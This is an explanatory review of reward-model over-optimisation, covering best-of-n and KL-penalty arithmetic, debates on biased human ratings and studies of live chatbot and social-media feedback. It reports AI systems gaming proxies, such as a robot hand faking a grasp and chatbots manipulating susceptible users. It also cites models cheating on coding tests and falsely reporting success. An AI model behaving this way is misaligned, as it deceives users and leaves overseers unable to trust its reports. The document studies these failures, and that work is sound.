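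Suppose an automated judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, of which 100 look doubtful and 900 look easy. A researcher gives each doubtful pair a 50 per cent chance of a human label and each easy pair a 5 per cent chance, so people label about 95 pairs. They find 25 mistakes among 50 doubtful pairs and two among 45 easy ones. Dividing each count by the chance of selection gives estimates of 25/0.5 = 50 mistakes among all the doubtful pairs and 2/0.05 = 40 among all the easy ones. If people had labelled only doubtful pairs, the researcher would have missed nearly half of the estimated mistakes. The estimate of 40 is very rough, with a standard error of about 28, but it is enough to justify checking more of the easy pairs.

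*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) extends the choice to three kinds of label. A model's own labels are the cheapest, a correct answer from a person is the most expensive, and a person's choice between two outputs falls in between in both cost and information. The paper's method selects which labels to buy within a budget and combines them into one estimate. Unlike the other experiments, it accounts for experts who don't have time to write a correct answer but may still be able to say which of two answers is better.

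## Optimising a system against a proxy

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model on a fixed set of items. By contrast, a chatbot trained against a reward model writes the answers that the reward model scores. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the chatbot will produce more of it, which is how over-optimisation begins. This happens even if experts rarely saw that kind of answer when they checked the reward model.

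### The argument from systematic rater error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most pessimistic argument about this in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AI systems far more capable than people to kill everyone. He argues in item 20 that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly must also learn those errors. If it then does whatever earns the highest rating, it will favour the cases that raters get wrong.

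*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a debate about this claim on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. Eli Tyre accepts that ratings are biased and expects a reward model trained on them to be wrong in some places and to lose some value there. But he doesn't see why a small, predictable error should be catastrophic.

John Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if the reward model is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are very far from what people want in some situations. One of his examples is a visit to a theme park, where queues take up 95 per cent of the time but perhaps 30 per cent of the memory, so a visitor's rating the next day will be too high. This matters little if the park only uses the ratings to choose between two cafés. But a system that designed whole parks for the highest rating could make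 the queues longer and longer, as long as each visit ended with a memorable ride.

Wentworth and Tyre both allow some exceptions to the claim that the reward model must be right everywhere. Wentworth notes that the model can be badly wrong about outcomes that it and people both rate very low, because the system will avoid them anyway. Tyre adds that some situations are too unlikely to matter. The reward model still has to be roughly right about everything the system might actually bring about, and nobody can list those things in advance for a very capable system.

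Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to read as many pages a day as possible, and he drifted towards light, easy books. This looks like an ordinary case of a crude measure, with no strange new situation involved. But page count may have been a fair measure for the books he was reading before, and trying to maximise it led him to books for which it was a poor one.

He also suggests that enough data might solve the problem. If people labelled a trillion situations as happy or unhappy, the labels might settle every important aspect of happiness. Wentworth agrees that an AI system would probably learn a decent concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. But the ratings determine the reward, so wherever ratings and happiness differ during training, a system that pursues ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness. More labels from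 the same raters would not change this.

Tyre is still unsure what training really produces. Raters reward a mixture of what looks good and what is good, and a system may learn early on not to hurt people and keep to that later. Wentworth expects more general systems to rely less on such habits and more on explicit planning towards a goal. Tyre thinks this is a good guess but expects real systems to surprise everyone. Wentworth also concedes that item 20 only describes what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, and doesn't show that training on ratings will produce such a system.

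The argument also needs a reason why people couldn't notice the problem and fix it. MIRI's reason, in item 3 of its list, is that people have to get a dangerously capable system right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Without this premise, over-optimisation is a fault that a company can repair, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Experiments can show whether systems exploit errors in a proxy, but they can't directly test whether people would get another try after the first serious failure.

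### The objection from label noise

Deep networks have learned well from data in which most labels were wrong, but in those experiments the errors didn't depend on the individual image. A rater's systematic errors depend on the item, so these results don't show that biased ratings would make a system only slightly worse.

The experiments also tested networks on ordinary images that the researchers had chosen beforehand. A network that classifies 90 per cent of them correctly gets the same result whichever images it gets wrong. If another program searches for the image that the network scores highest as a "7", it may find one unlike any in the test set. The network's accuracy on the test set is then a poor guide to whether that image shows a 7.

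In 2017, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI described a case with human raters. People watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed better at grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Extra raters watching from the same camera would have made the same mistake, but a second camera would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

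### Keeping the best of n outputs

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is to draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This invented example shows how a rare error can determine which output is kept. Each output's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is the value plus an independent error with the same distribution. One output in a hundred also has a feature, such as convincing references to sources that don't exist, that adds 7 to the error and subtracts 2 from the value. These outputs therefore average −2 in value and 5 in proxy score.

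An ordinary output with a proxy score of u has an expected value of u/2, because value and error vary equally and each accounts for half of the score on average. For an output with the feature, the expected value is −2 + (u − 5)/2, or u/2 − 4.5. For the output with the highest score, this gives

expected value = half the expected proxy score − 4.5 × chance that it has the feature

| Outputs drawn (n) | Expected proxy score | Chance of the feature | Expected value | Expected value if the feature didn't exist |
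|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 9% | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4.77 | 56% | −0.14 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 7.13 | 99% | −0.90 | 2.29 |

The value peaks at 0.82 with about a dozen draws and is below zero by 100 draws, while the proxy score rises throughout. In the last column, the proxy has only random error. This error also lowers the value, which is 2.29 with 1,000 draws instead of the 3.24 a perfect proxy would give, but the value never falls as the number of draws increases.

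An engineer who checked this proxy on random outputs would find little wrong with it, because its correlation with true value is 0.59 and it is only 0.07 too high on average. Prediction-powered inference would remove the 0.07 from an estimate of average quality, but subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which output scores highest.

The choice of outputs for experts to grade matters a great deal. Experts who grade ten random outputs have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the feature even once. If they instead grade ten winners, each with the highest proxy score out of 100 outputs, five or six will have it.

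The example shouldn't be taken too literally for very large n, because the expected value climbs back to −0.23 with 10,000 draws and reaches 0.29 with 100,000. By then, about 1,000 outputs have the feature, and the better ones among them still tend to score higher. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue notes that the outcome depends on how often extreme values and extreme errors occur. If extremely good outputs are easier to find than extremely large errors, selecting harder on the proxy eventually increases true value without limit. The same can happen if value and error are independent and extreme cases of both are very rare, as they are here. Another commenter objects that a real proxy may have almost nothing to do with true value outside its training data, so treating it as true value plus an error could be too optimistic.

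### What a penalty on drift can prevent

The robot in the 2017 experiment learned to move entirely from reward. A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, and developers usually penalise it for drifting too far from that starting point. Optimists about this kind of training think the penalty is an important difference, because if it keeps the chatbot close to ordinary human text, the chatbot should have little chance to find strange ways of getting high scores.

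The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the outputs of the new model. If β is the weight on this penalty, the best possible result of training is to multiply each output's old probability by

e^(proxy score / β)

and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the example above, the feature raises the average proxy score by 5. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds that an output has the feature by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the share of outputs with it from 1 to 60 per cent. The expected value is then −0.20. With β = 2, the share rises only to 11 per cent and the expected value is 0.28, so the heavier penalty gives a better chatbot with a lower proxy score.

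The starting model might show a much rarer behaviour, such as threatening the rater, once in a billion outputs. With the same bonus of 5 and β = 1, training raises this to about one in 7 million. This may partly explain why chatbots flatter people more readily than they threaten them, since flattery is common in human writing. But if the bonus were 25 instead of 5, the rare behaviour would make up about 99 per cent of outputs.

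Pessimists add that a model trained on much of the internet has seen many descriptions of how people make mistakes, which could make it easier for the model to exploit raters' errors. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the change is harmless. If a feature appears in 1 per cent of the original model's responses, a chatbot can show it every time with a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, whether the feature is a friendly greeting or invented medical advice.

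### Early experiments with reward models and users

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested the penalty with human judges by training language models to summarise Reddit posts under penalties of different strengths. As the penalty got weaker, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the judges liked the summaries more at first and then less. The experiment compared the reward model with human judgement, so it could not detect the judges' own mistakes.

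Repeating such tests with people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model as the source of correct labels and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. For best-of-n selection, the score from the large model closely followed the curve

quality = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β (here just a constant) depend on the proxy. On this curve, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more labels could withstand more optimisation. The size of the model they were optimising made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that bigger models necessarily exploit a proxy faster. But the "correct" labels came from a reward model similar to the proxies,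 so the proxies' errors may have been milder than the errors people make.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one test, only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check of randomly chosen conversations would mostly have found nothing wrong. The result doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour.

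### Retraining the proxy on fresh expert feedback

If optimisation makes a proxy unreliable, one remedy is to stop periodically, show experts what the system now produces, and update the proxy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks with no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans of the same length for AI alignment experiments.

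The "expert" in both tasks was a language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the research plans. Each wrote detailed comments and then gave a score. The proxy was the model in training, which graded the same kind of output it produced, using the expert's instructions. The expert was much more capable than the model in training, and Ye and Benton compare this gap to the one between human experts and the models they train.

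They first trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, and they treated these gains as the maximum achievable. They then trained against the fixed proxy. The expert's rating rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At its peak, it had risen by 8 per cent of the maximum gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39 per cent for research plans (about 7 points).

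Even these figures overstate how well the fixed proxy would do without expert labels. Ye and Benton had the expert check the model every 50 to 100 steps to find the peak, then went back to the best version. A company without expert labels wouldn't know when to stop, and would probably go past the peak.

The researchers tried two ways of updating the proxy. The one that needs fewer resources changes only the proxy's instructions. The expert model compares its own grading with the proxy's on a few outputs and writes a rubric, a list of what to look for and how much weight to give each item. The researchers generate 10 or 20 rubrics, test them on several hundred graded outputs, and average the scores from the best three. They train for 50 steps at a time and have the expert check 100 outputs after each round. When the expert's rating clearly falls, they generate new rubrics.

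The more resource-intensive method fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's comments and scores. Every few hundred steps, the researchers collect new outputs from the current model, have the expert grade them, and fine-tune the proxy again. For stories, the largest version used 20,000 expert grades at the start and 10,000 more at each update, while the smallest used 3,000 and 1,500. The table shows how much of the possible gain each method recovered, and how many times as many expert grades direct training needed.

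| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| Updated with new rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly, fewer grades | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly, more grades | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

New rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For research plans, they were no better than the fixed proxy. Ye and Benton suggest that a stronger model gains less from explicit grading advice. They also tried using the expert's comments to improve the instructions for writing, without changing the model's weights. This recovered nothing for stories and 25 per cent for research plans.

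The expert's comments were essential. When the researchers trained a story proxy only on the expert's scores, using as much data as in the largest version, over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A comment gives the expert's reason, but a score of 60 could reflect a dislike of the plot or the style, so a proxy may link the score to something irrelevant, such as length. This suggests that companies that pay experts to grade outputs should ask them to write down their reasons, even if each judgement then takes longer.

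Each update restored the scores-only proxy's agreement with the expert on current outputs, but that agreement collapsed as training continued. This is direct evidence that expert labels go out of date. It's less clear how much of the overall gain came from keeping them up to date, because the table compares a fixed proxy that had no training on expert grades with a retrained one that started with thousands.

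Ye and Benton also looked for a way to judge a proxy before training against it. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. For a small training step, they show that

change in the expert's average rating ≈ step size × average of (expert rating × proxy advantage)

If the two graders' advantages are positively correlated, a small step should improve the expert's rating. The formula holds only for the outputs the model currently produces. In later rounds, the expert's rating sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation well took about 1,000 expert grades, a large share of the cheaper methods' budget.

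The number of expert grades needed falls sharply but is still high. The cheaper rubric method used about 3,000 expert grades for stories, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training, so direct training must have used about 150,000. Recovering the whole gain with a third of that number would require experts to grade about 50,000 stories, which would take over 8,000 hours at ten minutes each. Recovering 80 per cent of the gain with 7,500 stories would take about 1,250 hours, which a company could reasonably pay for.

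Human experts may also be harder to imitate than Claude, because they disagree with each other and change their minds. Opus 4.1 wasn't perfectly consistent either: its scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Since the same expert model supplied the training grades and judged the results, learning its systematic errors would count as an improvement. Fresh expert feedback can correct a proxy that has drifted away from the expert, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern that the expert is wrong.

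### Choosing outputs for experts to check

Experts might find a proxy's errors sooner if they looked at the most suspicious outputs. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for outputs on which the proxy and the original language model disagree. They draw several answers to a prompt and calculate, for each one,

conflict = |standardised proxy score − standardised log-probability under the original model|

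The researchers standardise each number by subtracting the average over all the answers to that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If an answer's proxy score is 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1.5 below, the conflict is 3.5. The researchers then have people judge the answers with the most conflict, and use these judgements to retrain the reward model.

Liu and colleagues reason that a strong original model is usually trustworthy, so a flawed proxy does little harm where it agrees with that model. Where the two disagree, the proxy may be correcting the model or making its own mistake. In one example, somebody asks how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals. Neither model had learned about environmental damage as a category of harm. The original model gave the harmful answer a low probability, but the proxy gave it a high score, so training would have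 made that answer more common. They report that adding human judgements on a small number of such conflicts improved alignment on two tasks.

This should work well for a feature like the one in the best-of-n example, which is rare in the original outputs and gets a very high proxy score. Like RLTHF, it misses errors the two models agree on, such as flattery that the original model often produces and the proxy scores highly. It may also pick out many answers just because they are long, since each extra word lowers the probability of a text.

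Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing outputs by disagreement. They compared choosing outputs at random with choosing those on which the proxy was least consistent, or those on which it differed most from the expert. The resulting proxies agreed with the expert equally well. But the researchers chose only five or ten examples, from a pool of about 100, to put in a prompt or base a rubric on. With so few examples, luck probably mattered more than the selection method. A pool of 100 would also contain hardly any outputs with a rare fault.

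### Undetected errors in automated research

Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could go badly wrong even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage the work. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about what a system will do after release.

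Research systems trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers check draft papers containing 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and catch 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. Nine out of ten remaining errors are then subtle. If training also makes the system avoid whatever reviewers caught, the next drafts will contain fewer obvious errors and about as many subtle ones. Reviewers will find fewer errors and may trust the work more than they should.

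Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect worse from AI systems than from human researchers. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested. They can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read, or arguments that people can't follow.

The papers may also share a flaw, which can make the overall conclusion wrong even when each paper is sound by its own standards. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Ten papers each test for this with a method that always gives a reassuring result if the system is safe, and does so half the time if it isn't. If all ten results are reassuring and the tests are independent, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI systems behave,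 which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every test gives a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe. Ten reassuring results would then lower the risk only to about 9 per cent, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it further.

Human research is full of errors too, but science has progressed because later work exposes them. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but argue that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument, like Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, assumes that developers won't get such corrections, but they will get some if dangerous systems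 cause smaller accidents first.

Current systems do fail in ways that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Developers can study the errors they catch, but they can't tell from them how many subtler errors they miss.

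Developers could also give AI systems only work that people can check, such as code and proofs, and leave the judgements to people. This would avoid much of the problem in the early stages. But an AI system that writes safety tests still has to decide which behaviours to test for and how to describe the results, and each decision can affect the conclusion. Competing developers would also be tempted to hand over more of the judgements as the systems improve.

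Another reply is that experts can teach a model to judge research, the role Claude Opus 4.5 had in the experiment with research plans. That result is encouraging because there are no clear criteria for grading research plans. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment shows only that Opus 4.5 rated them higher. If the experts share a blind spot, a proxy that imitates them perfectly will have it too.

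Bowkis and colleagues base their case on reasoning about training and examples from current models. They don't measure how often errors get past reviewers, or whether AI systems do worse than people in this respect. To find out, they propose giving an AI system the notes from a project that finished after its training data ends, and comparing its conclusions with what the project found. They also propose having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and counting how many a second team finds with AI help.

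## Live tests, audits and failures in deployed products

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probably provides the best evidence so far for training a chatbot on behavioural labels. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Engineers at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to train a language model, and tested the result on live traffic.

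### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher for every 10-point rise in the share of answers they gave a heart on their first day, and 5 per cent higher for the same rise in thumbs-up. But a 10-point rise is very large, because users add hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages. Even if hearts caused people to return, which a correlation can't show, 28 per cent more hearts would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent.

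The reward model was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart on the last answer. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although users are more inclined to react in some conversations than in others, as is also true of copying. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a friendly note.

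A heart also applies to only one answer, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, the engineers took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a model to predict whether that answer had won. It was only about 3 per cent less accurate than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

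The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. The engineers also used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. Predicting which version will get more hearts is easier than predicting which answer will, because random errors average out over many answers. Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions remain once training starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

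For the live test, the engineers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and another for safety, with a weight of 0.3, both trained on experts' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart model, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to a version at random and collected about a million prompts for each.

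| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 19 per cent) and by 28 per cent with the larger (19 to 37 per cent). The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though the same user may send dozens. This could easily matter for the smaller gain, which is only just statistically significant.

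The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the smaller weight and 16 per cent with the larger, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. Its reward model was trained on pairs of answers, so the difference between two scores can be read as the log-odds that annotators would prefer one answer to the other. On that scale, they would prefer the answer from the version without hearts to the one from the version with the larger weight about 56 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

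The safety results are harder to interpret. The heart model gave low scores to valid refusals, since people rarely thank a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped. They relied on the safety reward model to compensate, which it did only partly. With the smaller weight, the chatbot refused fewer harmless requests and gave more unsafe answers, as one would expect if it had simply become less willing to refuse. With the larger weight, it again gave more unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests hardly fell.

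The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, presumably because people who say goodbye have often had a pleasant chat. Training on hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes, and in some conversations the version with the larger weight said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

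But goodbyes can't explain most of the gain. If an extra 2 per cent of messages contain "bye" and those messages are twice as likely to get a heart, hearts rise by only about 2 per cent. The rest probably came from the warmer tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement. The heart model was a poor guide for factual questions because it was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

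A randomised test of this size measures hearts very well, but it gives much less information about the other 99.9 per cent of messages, which got no heart under any version. It also doesn't compare behavioural labels with expert labels, because every version used both expert-trained reward models, so none learned from hearts alone. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to check new models only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They suggest stopping the goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when the expert-trained model also rates the answer as helpful.

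### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Social media companies have trained on behaviour for much longer. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A comment counts as engagement even if the commenter hates the post. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described a BuzzFeed post about things white people say that received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti blamed a change to Facebook's ranking meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed made its money from posts that spread on social media. A Facebook spokesperson told CBS News that the change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for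 decades before such platforms existed.

To see how far engagement departs from what people want, researchers have to ask them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The second list is a control, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then judged the tweets from both lists, mixed in random order.

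The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Judgement | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Political tweets from the ranked list worsened readers' opinion of the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers reported feeling happier with the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Before the study, Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because companies choose rankings that bring people back.

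The bottom row of the table matters most for training. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a participant would prefer a random ranked tweet to a random recent one about 52 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent of the time for political tweets. Yet people's behaviour strongly favours the ranked feed. In an experiment that Twitter ran for years, users with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets per day. An engineer looking only at this figure would conclude that the ranking served users very well, and miss that it was choosing political tweets they said they didn't want.

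Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But hostility fell almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while tweets attacking the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. A feed that follows stated wishes could therefore give people a more one-sided view of politics.

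Breaking ties differently avoided this. Participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets had the same rating. When the researchers put tied tweets without hostility first, instead of ordering ties at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. Both results come from exploratory analyses of a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

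The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally rate twenty tweets in a row when they read a feed. The audit also covers only one point in time. If users have learned to write angry tweets because those spread, the chronological list will contain more of them too, and the comparison will understate the ranking's effect.

Experiments at Meta in 2020 seem to contradict the audit. Malhotra's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that Facebook users who saw the newest posts first were shown more political content, and more posts that Meta's model classified as untrustworthy, than users with the normal feed. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy posts rose by 70 per cent and time spent fell by 20 per cent. On Instagram, the share rose by 20 per cent and time spent fell by 10 per cent. The experiments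 found no significant effect on how much people disliked their political opponents.

The results probably differ because Meta's normal feed doesn't rank by engagement alone. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, point out that it also uses quality scores, so switching to a chronological feed removes those along with the engagement predictions. The outcomes measured also differ, since a post can be both trustworthy and angry. To isolate the effect of engagement labels, a platform would have to remove only the engagement predictions.

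### Surveys as labels for a feed

Platforms can also ask users directly, by showing a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" with a small random sample of posts. They then train a model to predict how any user would answer it about any post. A few careful judgements then help rank every post, as in the designs where a language model imitates raters. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop for current and former staff of large platforms, and five of the seven platforms taking part already used such surveys.

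The random sample is a major advantage because a small fraction of users produces most clicks, comments and complaints, so a feed trained on engagement mainly reflects what these people like. A survey can reach everyone else, if they answer. Survey questions can also be more specific than a like. Someone who likes a photograph of a celebrity at an awards ceremony may care about the celebrity, the ceremony or the dress.

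The predictions aren't very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its model's predictions and users' actual answers. By the formula for prediction-powered inference, adding such predictions to a sample of answers helps only as much as collecting about 4 per cent more answers, so the model is nearly useless for estimating average satisfaction, though it can still be useful for ranking. If a feed chooses from 100 posts and shows the one with the highest predicted answer, the expected answer is about half a standard deviation above average, assuming normal distributions. This benefit depends on the correlation holding for the highest-scoring posts, where proxies tend to be least reliable. Several platforms also found that the same model worked differently for pets and politics, or for different users, so they may need to survey some topics or groups of users separately.

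The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make others angry. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar and barely distinguishes somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. On five-point scales nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, which is presumably why YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" in which the three middle options are all degrees of good.

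In 2020, Facebook surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and moved the worst posts down the feed. Users then saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. A second version demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce how often people opened Facebook, and the company approved it.

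A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no power to make such decisions. But the engineers wrote in their summary that the decline in visits "motivated us to try a different approach". Survey labels had changed the ranking model's objective, but Facebook still chose which version to release partly by how users behaved. Better training labels have a limited effect if a company rejects every model that lowers engagement.

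Cunningham and colleagues list several tests that went better, taken from Facebook's leaked internal documents. When Facebook used predicted answers to "worth your time" in ranking political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent over 15 days. In another test, engineers trained a model on a sparse behavioural label, users clicking the X on a post to hide it. Using this model in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and reduced widely shared inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 per cent. Unlike an angry comment, clicking the X is a deliberate act with a clear meaning.

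Platforms can also make ordinary engagement more reliable by looking at who engages. An internal Facebook study found that comments popular with politically diverse users were of much higher quality than comments popular with users who agreed with each other. Twitter used the same idea in its Birdwatch programme, now Community Notes, which favours notes that people on opposite sides of an issue rate as helpful. If liberals and conservatives each tend to approve of attacks on the other side, that habit can't explain why both approve of the same comment. This method cancels only errors that point in opposite directions, so it doesn't help with a misleading headline that attracts everybody.

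Platforms can also stop using a label where it works badly. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they had also changed how they rank political and health posts.

### When a short test gives the wrong answer

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. Such short experiments can mislead even a company that cares only about its own traffic. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality scores, which mostly meant that it stopped demoting clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

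YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos it considered trashy. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Both examples became public through leaks, books or the companies themselves, and they may not be typical. But they fit the experience of the workshop's participants, who generally believed that many quality scores increase retention in the long run. A behavioural label measured over years may therefore agree with experts much better than the same label measured over days, but it is available too late to train a model that the company wants to launch next month.

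Companies could instead ask users how satisfied they are with the whole service, but changes to ranking hardly affect the answers. Effects on well-being, political polarisation and similar outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

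Rankings may still be harmful even if an experiment finds no measurable effect. An experiment on individual users can't detect changes that affect everyone, such as publishers writing angrier headlines to suit the algorithm. A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1 per cent change overall could be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. For example, diet videos that are fine for most people may harm someone with an eating disorder.

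### GPT-4o in April 2025

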